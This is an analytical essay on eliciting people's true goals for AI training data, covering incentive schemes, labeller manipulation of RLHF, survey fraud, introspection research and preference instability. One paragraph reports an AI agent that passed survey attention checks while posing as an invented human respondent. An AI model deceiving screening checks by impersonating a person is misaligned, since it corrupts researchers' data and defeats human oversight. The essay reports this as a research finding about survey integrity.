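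Her figure affects whether she works but not how much the shift pays, so she has nothing to gain by bargaining. If $80 is enough for her but she says $120, she misses a shift she would have liked when the draw is $100. If she says $50, she may have to work for $60. The procedure assumes that she understands this, trusts the draw and knows her own lowest price. It also works only for things the two sides can trade. The hospital would learn what a night is worth to her, but not whether she wants the money for a flat or for her mother's care.

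A proper scoring rule rewards forecasts so that people maximise their expected reward by reporting the probability they really believe. One such rule pays $1 × (1 − (result − forecast)²), where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A nurse who thinks there is a 70% chance that she will resign within a year can expect 79 cents if she says 70%, but only 75 cents if she says 50% and 70 cents if she says 100%. This rule assumes that she cares only about the average payment, and not about risk or who sees her forecast. A few cents will not persuade her to answer truthfully if her manager might see it.

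The rule also requires an outcome to score answers against, and private goals usually have none that would show which answer was true. A researcher can check a year later whether the nurse resigned, but resigning fits a wish for better pay, shorter hours or a different manager equally well.

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way round this in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If a nurse gives answer k, her score is

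ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share. The part after the plus sign rewards accurate predictions. It is a sum over all possible answers j, where yⱼ is the nurse's own prediction for the share of people giving answer j. The positive number α sets how much prediction counts.

For example, suppose everyone in a large hospital knows that either 60% or 20% of the nurses mainly want better pay, with equal odds, and that the rest mainly want to care for patients. A nurse who wants better pay takes her own case as evidence. She now thinks 60% is the right figure with probability 75%, so she predicts that 50% of nurses will answer "pay". A nurse who mainly wants to care for patients gives 60% a probability of only one third, and predicts 33%. If everyone else answers truthfully, the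 answers earn these scores before the prediction part is added:

| Answer | Score if 60% want better pay | Score if 20% do | Average expected by a nurse who wants better pay | Average expected by a nurse who wants to care for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay" | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| "Patients" | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Each nurse expects to do best by telling the truth, even though nobody can check her goal. The prediction part only gives her a reason to predict carefully. With α = 1, a nurse who predicts that 50% will answer "pay" loses 0.02 if 60% do.

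*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the truth serum among the ways to pay for honest feedback in RLHF when nobody can observe the right answer. It is the only payment scheme described here that could apply directly to a private goal, but its assumptions are hard to meet. The group must be large, its members must start with the same beliefs about it, and each must expect the others to be honest. If the nurse thinks her colleagues will all write "patients", she may do better by writing it too. The bonus must also be worth more to her than keeping her motive secret. The scheme rewards what she sincerely believes about herself, so a nurse who is wrong about her own motives earns as much as one who is right.

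People may also misunderstand the payments. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested a widely used scoring rule. It pays in chances to win a fixed prize, so in theory people's attitudes to risk shouldn't affect their answers. The experimenters gave participants the probabilities to report, which made false reports easy to spot. Explaining how the payments worked led to more false reports. People tended to shift their answers towards 50%. When people chose among the payment schemes without reporting a belief, most did not pick the one that was best for them in theory.

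A researcher might do better to tell people that answering truthfully is in their interest, without explaining how the incentive works. But respondents would then be relying more on the researcher's word than on the incentive, and a nurse who distrusts the hospital has no reason to accept that word.

### Labellers who want to steer the model

People who compare outputs for RLHF may have another reason to answer falsely, because their answers help decide how the model behaves. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what happens when labellers misreport their preferences to influence the model. They call a training method strategyproof if reporting false preferences never gets a labeller a model that suits their true preferences better on average, whatever the other labellers report.

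Their proof that existing methods fail this test uses an example with two labellers. Suppose one cares only about directness and the other only about warmth. Reply A scores ½ for each quality, and reply B scores ¾ for directness and 0 for warmth. If both labellers are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has ¾, so the method picks A. Now suppose the labeller who wants directness pretends to dislike warmth just as strongly. A's reported value is then 0 for that labeller and ½ for the other, while B's total is still ¾, so the method picks B. The lie raises the liar's benefit from ½ to ¾ and reduces the other labeller's from ½ to 0.

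Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single labeller can make one existing method select an almost worthless model by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about.

Preventing this completely can do just as much harm. The paper proves that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable benefit to the group. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must follow one fixed person, choose between two fixed options, or randomly mix such rules. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite reply, which they value at 1 and the other nine consider worthless, but all like the same second choice almost as much as their favourite. Following one labeller gives the group a total benefit of 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly 10.

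The paper's own method is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each labeller puts on each feature of a reply, then takes the median for each feature. If three labellers put weights of −1, 1 and 2 on warmth, the median is 1, and it stays at 1 even if the labeller at −1 claims to be at −100. The average would drop from 0.67 to about −32. The method then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. Labellers can gain less by lying as each one supplies more comparisons, and with enough labellers and data the model approaches the best one for the group.

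This guarantee holds only if the model can vary each feature independently, which often isn't possible. For example, a reply can't easily be both very short and very thorough. The median also gives no extra weight to a labeller who really does feel a hundred times more strongly than the rest.

A strategyproof rule, under which no one gains by misreporting their preferences, may lose much less total benefit with real preferences than in the worst case. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examined one such rule, which picks one participant at random for each decision and does what that person would want. They applied it to four sets of recorded human choices and measured how much of the best achievable total benefit it lost.

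| Choices | Share of benefit lost |
|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which reply from a language model is better | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% |

The language model data came from 2,387 people, and for a group of that size the 1/k limit would allow a loss of more than 99.9%. The loss is smaller when most people have broadly similar preferences. Even so, a quarter of the benefit is a lot to lose if few labellers are lying. These calculations also assume that the recorded choices are honest.

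Whether a labeller gains by lying also depends on how the developer uses the answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that ordinary RLHF can act like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose three labellers prefer X to Y to Z and two prefer Y to Z to X. Honest answers give Y seven points and X six. If the three who rank X first falsely claim to prefer Z to Y, Y drops to four points and X wins.

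That lie works only if the developer then uses the single top-scoring option. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF is strategyproof, meaning that no labeller gains by lying, under certain conditions. These include that honest labellers always pick the option they prefer, and that the finished model faces the same mix of choices as the labellers did. Such a model reproduces the labellers' split on each choice, so a false vote for Z over Y makes it produce Z more often. If honest labellers sometimes waver, one who never wavers gains some extra influence, but that person's choices still indicate which option they really prefer.

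Another approach is to reward labellers over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for a rule that gives honest workers more influence or pay than they could get by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a related design by Hao and Duan, meant to identify the most accurate labeller. That goal makes sense for questions with a right answer, but people who want different things can all report their own preferences accurately.

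All of this concerns what labellers could gain by lying, not how often they do. A contractor who gives only a few of thousands of answers has little reason to answer strategically, while an organised group rating a model's political answers has much more. Strategyproofness also doesn't help when labellers have no real preference to misreport. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider this a more basic problem.

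### What payment does to the answers

Even a flat fee can change what people say, because it attracts people who want to finish quickly. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that paying more may not fix this, since payment can weaken people's own interest in a task. They cite a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children promised a reward for drawing spent less of their free time on it afterwards than the other children, and the drawings they made for the reward were rated slightly worse. Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia, whose volunteers produce good work without pay. Neither example closely resembles a survey about personal goals, which few people would fill in for fun. Their argument is therefore stronger as a warning against relying on money alone than as a case for not paying.

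Paid respondents can now finish faster by letting a language model answer. In a 2025 study, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed people on a popular site for recruiting research participants, and 34% said they had used language models to help with open-ended survey questions. The true share may be higher, since some people may not have admitted it. The researchers also compared language models' answers with answers people wrote before ChatGPT's release. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, especially when they described social groups.

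Chatbot-written answers are a serious problem for a dataset of goals, because open-ended questions are the most likely to bring out an unusual goal. A nurse who pastes such a question into a chatbot will probably submit a fluent answer about caring for patients. A developer who trains a model on her answer is training it on another model's prediction of what a nurse would say, recorded as a human goal.

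Screening is unlikely to catch all of this. Sean Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes an AI agent that fills in surveys on its own. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which are questions meant to expose careless or automated respondents, and kept its answers consistent with an invented age, income and background. The experiment shows that this kind of fraud is possible but doesn't measure how common it is, and models have improved a good deal since. Collectors who need to know that a person wrote the answers will probably have to recruit people whose identity they can confirm, and watch or talk to them while they answer, which takes away some of the anonymity that makes people frank.

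Santy and colleagues suggest designing tasks that people find worth doing for their own sake. For collecting data on people's goals, the most promising version may be a service that uses each person's answers to help that person. A nurse has good reason to tell a job-search assistant that she wants better pay, because a false answer would bring her the wrong jobs. If hospitals were paying for the service, she would have less reason to tell it the lowest salary she would accept.

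## Do people know what they want and why they act?

A job-search assistant may give the nurse a good reason to be honest, but she can only tell it what she knows. She may not know why she picked one hospital over another. She may have goals that don't come to mind when she is asked about them. Or she may act from a motive, such as her need for recognition, that she would sincerely deny having. Each possibility needs its own evidence. There is good evidence that people forget to mention some of their goals, but much weaker evidence that they have hidden motives, and they can explain some of their choices better than most experts expected.

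### What made someone choose

A 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson makes the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which they asked people to compare four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people instead cited differences they thought they saw.

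These people were wrong about what caused their choice, but they may have been right about their goal, which was presumably to pick the best pair. Since the pairs were identical, that goal gave them no reason to prefer one over another, so position could affect their choice. Similarly, the nurse might pick the last of several equally well-paid jobs on a list and say she chose it because of its friendly advertisement. Her explanation would be wrong, but she could still have wanted better pay.

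In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants to pick one of two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one and asked why they had picked it. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. It is weaker when people already hold opinions on the subject. In a later study of moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their answers.

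Wu tried the same trick on the kind of task that supplies data for RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better answer in each pair. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%. One had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The answer shown in its place wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

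A missed swap doesn't imply a corrupted training signal, although Wu treats it as one. Wu's participants chose before the swap, and in ordinary annotation the developer records the answer that the person picked, without switching it afterwards. Missing the swap suggests that participants remembered their choice poorly or cared little about it, but people can judge two answers sensibly and forget them a moment later. Showing people the same pairs again to see whether they choose the same way would test the labels better, which Wu leaves to future work. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but those experiments assume a share of wrong labels instead of measuring it.

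The participants' written reasons also suggest that many of the original choices were not arbitrary. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reason matched the answer the person had originally chosen. It matched the swapped answer in 21%, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. Some participants also noticed the swaps without saying so at the time. Of the 39 who never objected, nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

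The experiment is more worrying for anyone who collects reasons as well as choices. Participants who missed a swap wrote reasons about as long as their genuine ones, in about the same time, so a developer couldn't have used length or timing to tell the two apart. An AI assistant that guesses people's goals and asks them to confirm could have the same problem. If it tells the nurse that she said she wanted shorter hours, she may agree and explain why. Her answer might even change what she wants. Wu cites experiments in which false feedback about people's choices of faces affected their later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

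### How well people can explain their choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found much more self-knowledge. In three of their studies, each participant made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. For example, someone who keeps choosing the home with less traffic nearby, even when it is smaller, must care more about traffic than about size.

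For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the reported weights and the estimated ones. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such pattern. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

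People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Some people weigh every attribute, while others take a shortcut, such as deciding on one attribute alone. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, if any, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

To test whether participants had worked out their weights afterwards by thinking back over their choices, the researchers showed other people all of one participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they guessed the weights. These observers did worse than the participants, with average correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that an attentive observer can't learn from the choices alone. This is a good reason to ask people about their goals even when their behaviour is fully recorded.

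The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. The mean guess was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which only three of them gave. The guesses may have been low partly because studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs up all the attributes. Only 40% of participants in the new studies chose that way, so the assumption could make accurate reports look wrong.

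By contrast, a student thesis by Farber (2026) suggests that people have little insight into what drives their choices. Farber gave 471 people 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, then asked them to rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random ranking. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much weight a person gives each of nine attributes, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the estimates. The studies by Morris and colleagues deserve more trust because they used 100 choices per person and checked their method on simulated decision-makers with known weights.

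The researchers made the task easy, though, by telling participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose and by supplying the list of attributes. Participants didn't have to think of attributes themselves or say whether an option's place on the screen had swayed them. People could therefore report accurately how much traffic mattered and still miss an influence like the position of the stockings. Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the researchers' other measures, including questionnaires about self-insight, predicted who would do well, so a collector can't find reliable respondents by asking people how well they know themselves.

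If a researcher asks the nurse how much weight she gave to pay, hours and distance when she chose between jobs, her answer should therefore be fairly reliable.

### Goals that don't come to mind

People do much worse when they have to list their objectives themselves. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then ticked the objectives that were relevant to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of these matched something they had already written. The ticked objectives without a match were ones they recognised but had not listed.

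Two studies asked students about choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. A third asked 28 students about the summer internships they were applying for at the time, and gave them a week to think. The results were nearly identical. On average, students ticked about 14 objectives but had listed fewer than seven of those themselves.

The missing objectives were often important. In one of the business school studies, students ranked their top ten objectives a week after making their lists, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of unaided. The study found that 35% had not listed the objective they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five.

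Ticking a box is easier than thinking of a goal, so some people may have ticked anything that sounded sensible. The internship study provides a partial check, because students later rated the objectives for importance on a scale from 1 to 9. Those they had listed averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognised averaged 6.8. Improving their communication skills, which few students had ticked, averaged 4.7. Mentoring other employees, which nobody had mentioned and which wasn't on the master list, averaged 2.9. The students were clearly not approving everything, but some may still have formed a goal on reading it, which would make it a constructed preference. The studies also didn't test whether the forgotten objectives had influenced anyone's choice.

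Bond and colleagues also describe interviews with 12 executives at Seagate, a disk-drive maker that was setting up a software company. Each interview lasted about an hour and included prompts about customers, shareholders and the executive's own hopes. The average executive named 14 of the 39 specific objectives on the combined list, or 36%. This is weaker evidence about personal goals, because the executives endorsed the combined list as a group, as a statement of the company's goals.

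When people forget to mention a goal, conclusions about the goals they do mention can be distorted. Suppose the nurse lists pay and hours but forgets that she wants to live near her mother, where jobs pay less. If she turns down better-paid jobs elsewhere, a model that has only her list and her choices will underestimate how much she cares about pay. Bond and colleagues warn that choice models built on people's own lists will often have this fault, which statisticians call omitted variable bias.

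### What helps people say what they want

Only asking people to check their lists of objectives achieves very little. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average, then tried again with one of six instructions. All but the simplest instruction included a message that people usually list less than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones matter just as much as those they listed.

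| Instruction for the second try | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| The message, then add any more | 2.77 |
| The message, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| The message, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| The message, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| The message, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 |

Students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones (7.2 and 7.3 out of 9), which suggests that the high target didn't lead them to pad their lists. The message seems to have worked by convincing people that they had more objectives to find, since 80% of those who were only told to "review your list" added nothing.

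Giving examples at the start didn't help. In another of these experiments, students who saw four sample objectives for choosing a business school later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. The samples included the school's reputation, its ranking and the reputation of its faculty, so they may have kept people thinking about prestige. Bond and colleagues therefore recommend showing a master list only after people have tried on their own. A dataset should also record whether each goal came before or after the list, because people are more likely to have taken the later ones from the list.

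A master list is possible only when someone can predict the likely goals. For more open-ended tasks, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, trained language models to help users find out what they want. They reasoned that asking "what tone would you like?" doesn't help someone who doesn't know. People writing or designing something often discover what they want by seeing versions they like or dislike.

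The researchers trained the models on conversations with users simulated by a language model. Each simulated user had a tree of wishes, from vague to specific. At first, a user might be able to say only that it wanted a poem about an animal. If the model being trained offered a poem about a dog, the user might discover that it wanted a pet, and could then discover that it wanted a cat. The model earned one point for each wish the user discovered and lost up to one point for a long reply. This rewarded it for offering varied options while the user was vague and for refining a draft once the user's wishes became clearer.

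Training helped a little in most of the simulated tests. Kim and colleagues scored each model on the share of users' wishes it uncovered, counting only wishes that some models, but not all, had uncovered. In creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, uncovered 45.2% of these, compared with 39.0% when the model was only told to help users discover what they wanted. In technical writing, the trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, did no better than the original. Telling Llama to help, without training it, made it worse, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer.

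Kim and colleagues also asked 75 people to write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the version that had only been told to help. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, a difference of one person between the trained version and the original. Some users said the trained version had anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming or too standardised. The study measured users' satisfaction, not whether they ended up with a more accurate idea of their goals.

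The simulated users had all their wishes from the start, so the models could only uncover them. Real people may adopt a wish because a model suggested it, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this would give the model more influence over what people want. They found that people clearly reversed a preference in only four of the 75 conversations, which one would expect whether the models were uncovering stable wishes or people were going along with suggestions. If an assistant shows the nurse three jobs and she picks the one with a training budget, the record should include all three, so later readers can see where the idea of training came from.

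### Motives that people would deny

All these aids assume that people will recognise a goal when they see it. The psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues argued that people can fail to recognise some of their own motives. In their theory, behaviour is guided by two separate systems: needs that work through emotion and outside awareness, which psychologists call implicit motives, and the values, beliefs and goals that people ascribe to themselves. If this is right, the nurse could want recognition, read the word on a master list, and still sincerely leave it unticked.

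Since researchers can't ask about implicit motives directly, they usually infer them from stories people make up. *Enhancing Congruence between Implicit Motives and Explicit Goal Commitments* describes a version in which participants look at each of six pictures, such as a ship's captain or a couple by a river, for ten seconds and then have four minutes to make up a story about it. A trained coder counts the references to achievement, power and affiliation (friendly relationships with others). Someone whose characters keep trying to impress or control people gets a high score for power.

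These scores are only weakly related to what people say about themselves. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 56 samples with 6,151 people who had taken both a story test and a questionnaire. The overall correlation was 0.13, so either measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. For individual motives, the correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power.

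One possible reason is that the story tests are poor. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* points out that noisy measurements lower a correlation. *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT* (Gruber and Kreuzpointner, 2013) reports that these tests mostly show inadequate internal consistency, meaning that their parts don't agree well with one another. It attributes this to the usual calculation, which treats each picture as a separate question. Treating each coding category as a question instead generally gave better results.

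Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for noise, but probably not by enough. Their reliability figures for the stories, which averaged 0.86, mostly measure agreement between coders. Coders can agree on how to score a story even if its writer would have written a different one a week later. The review *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* reports correlations of 0.41 to 0.85 when people repeat other tests of implicit motives, and comparable results for story tests.

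The lowest of those figures, 0.41, gives a rough upper limit on how much noise could be lowering the correlation. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The observed correlation was 0.095 and the questionnaires' reliability averaged about 0.75, so the corrected correlation is 0.095 / √(0.41 × 0.75), or about 0.17. Even quite unreliable story tests would therefore not explain why the two measures disagree so much.

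It is harder to show that the stories reveal what moves people. A low correlation means that the two tests measure different things, but the story test could be measuring a taste for a certain kind of story. In support of story tests, Köllner and Schultheiss cite research in which these tests and questionnaires predicted different outcomes. Specialists also disagree about which tests measure implicit motives. In one picture test, people judge ready-made statements instead of writing stories. Two of its creators have presented it as a measure of implicit motives, but Schultheiss (2021), in a commentary on Weineck and colleagues' *Discrepancies Between Explicit Feelings of Power and Implicit Power Motives*, argues that it measures something close to self-reported motives.

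Even a valid score would be of limited use in a dataset of goals. It might show that the nurse has a strong general need for power or affiliation, but not that this need led her to apply for a particular job.

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in the 1970s that people hide some motives from themselves to hide them better from others, since someone who believes her own story shows no signs of lying. Unlike McClelland's theory, this theory of self-deception holds that people gain something from being ignorant of their motives. If so, their mistakes about their motives should usually flatter them.

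The evidence here doesn't settle whether people deceive themselves this way. The need for power is probably the least respectable of the three, and it showed the weakest link between stories and questionnaires, as the theory would predict. But the difference from the other two needs could be due to chance, or to people knowing they wanted power and not admitting it. Self-deception also can't explain every mistake, because people don't look better for denying that they chose stockings by position.

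Wang, Tang and He cite only Abraham Maslow for their claim that people often don't know what they want. Maslow sorted human needs into a hierarchy, from hunger and safety up to esteem and self-actualization, and held that people generally attend to the lower ones first. He also believed that people are often unaware of these needs, but a classification of needs can't show how often people are wrong about their own. Showing that would require comparing what people say with an independent measure of their motives, and the story tests are a disputed attempt at such a measure. An annotator also can't tell from the hierarchy which need lies behind a given action. The nurse's application for a better-paid job could go under safety, because of the money, or under esteem, because of the hospital's reputation.

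## Do stated goals stay the same from one asking to the next?

A person who knows her goal and reports it honestly may still give a different answer next time. Suppose the nurse tells an outside researcher in March that better pay matters most to her, then in April says that shorter hours do. She may have ticked the wrong box. She may have had no settled view and answered each time based on what was on her mind, such as a large bill in March and a run of night shifts in April. Or her goal may really have changed, either on its own or because something influenced her, such as an AI assistant that kept showing her part-time jobs.

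A developer should treat these cases differently. Slips are errors and should be averaged out. Answers formed on the spot show what she was considering at the time, but not a lasting goal. If her goal changed, both answers were correct when she gave them, so the developer needs to know their dates. If the developer's product changed her goal, training on the April answer would reward the product for changing it.

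### How often answers change within two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with their details rearranged to make them harder to recognise. In the larger of the two studies, the patients differed in five ways, including how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. The researchers analysed answers from 52 of its 82 recruits, excluding those who completed less than half the choices. The smaller study had usable answers from 19 people.

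Some pairs were easy, in that nearly everyone chose the same patient. On these, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time in the larger study. The smaller study had only one pair that really divided people, and the figure for it was 10%. (The abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%.)

The chance that two answers contradict each other is higher than it appears from these figures. Someone who gives her less common answer 14% of the time will contradict herself in about 24% of pairs of answers (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). The average across participants is lower, roughly a fifth, because some always gave the same answer while others gave each answer about half the time.

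Close calls explain the changed answers better than slips or haste do. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much priority that person gave each patient, and people changed their answers more often when the two priorities were similar. Some may have found the choice hard. Others may have thought both patients equally deserving, and could pick either one on different days without changing their minds. Slips can't explain much of the change, because they would have affected the easy pairs too. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

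The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Two models of the same person predicted the same choice for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of two different people. These figures make people look less consistent than they are, because much of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few choices. Even for a perfectly consistent simulated decision-maker, the models' predictions matched only 89% of the time.

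None of the participants had a stake in who got the kidney, and probably few had thought about the question before. The nurse has thought about her pay many times, so her answers about it may well be steadier. But if pay and hours matter about equally to her, her answers will waver in the same way when she is forced to choose between them. Letting her answer "about the same" would record her view more accurately.

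### Answers from people with no opinion

People sometimes answer a question on which they have no opinion, to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. Political scientists call such an answer a non-attitude. The idea comes from Philip Converse, who studied Americans interviewed several times between 1956 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he reported that only about 13 in 20 people took the same side on a typical policy question two years later. If everyone had guessed, 10 in 20 would have done so.

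Six people with fixed opinions and 14 who guess would produce that result, since about seven of the guessers would match their earlier answer by chance. This model fitted one of Converse's questions, about the government's role in housing and electric power, almost perfectly. It fitted other questions closely too, though a few people seemed to have really changed their minds on those. Loyalty to a political party was far more stable than any opinion on policy, and opinions were less stable the further a question was from people's own lives. Answers about someone's job should therefore be more stable than answers about foreign aid.

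Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead blamed vague wording and vague answer categories, rather than respondents, for almost all of the inconsistency. The nurse might have a firm view of her working life and still waver over whether "work-life balance" is important to her, because the phrase could mean shorter shifts or fewer weekends. Other researchers doubt that vagueness explains everything, partly because a single question about party loyalty gets answers as stable as a scale of 25 questions. In collecting goals, clearer wording would help people whose views the question fails to capture, but people with no view need the option of saying so.

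### Answers that depend on how someone asks

People often have several relevant considerations but no firm opinion, because they have never weighed the considerations against each other. They weigh them when someone asks, and the form of the question affects which ones come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference.

His best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated in 1971 with pairs of bets such as these:

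| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Risky | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose the safe bet when offered both. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, the same people often name a higher price for the risky one, say $5 against $3.50. If those prices show what the bets are worth to them, they should have chosen the risky bet. A common explanation is that people focus on the chance of winning when they choose, but on the sums of money when they name a price, so they start from $16 and don't come down far enough.

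The reversals mostly go in one direction, so they are a systematic error that collecting more data or repeating the same question would not remove. The nurse might likewise choose a secure job over one with a large possible bonus, yet put a higher value on the job with the bonus when asked what each is worth to her. A dataset with only her choice, or only her valuations, would make her preference look more settled than it is.

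### Inconsistent ratings of AI systems

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to the human ratings used in RLHF, which they sort into four types. A non-attitude contains no information about the rater's values, and they suggest discarding it or giving it less weight. A constructed preference contains some information but may not hold in another setting. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or from the rater misreading it. A genuine preference is worth training on, even if the rater hasn't fully decided.

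To tell these apart, they propose checking whether a person's ratings stay similar when the same item is repeated later, when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't, when the order of the options changes, and across different items that involve the same value. None of these checks would detect that two raters understand "helpful" differently if each rater is consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They based these labels partly on whether anyone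 could plausibly have a preference about such content, so the labels are informed guesses about what the raters were thinking.

These 44 cases also don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. In their broader count, 136 of 683 closely matched pairs (20%) had gaps of at least 15 points. But in 71 of those 136 pairs, the chatbot's replies were not identical, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently.

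For the test of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. They picked out three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

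### What happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, but their appendix supports a figure of only 11.3%. They split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and repeatedly drew panels of five. Verdicts from the more consistent half differed from those of panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Verdicts from the less consistent half differed on 11. Adding the two gives 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% comes from, but removing the less consistent half would reverse only the 17.

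Even counting only a random half of the raters would probably reverse some verdicts, because many of the requests are borderline. Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of them to fall near the middle of the range of harm.

A bigger problem is that this analysis measured inconsistency across different requests rather than by repeating the same ones. It compared how much a person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied among requests picked at random from all those the person had rated. Requests on the same theme can range from mild to severe, so someone who carefully tells them apart can come out as inconsistent. Someone who gives every request about self-harm the same high score comes out as consistent, which might also help explain why the consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average.

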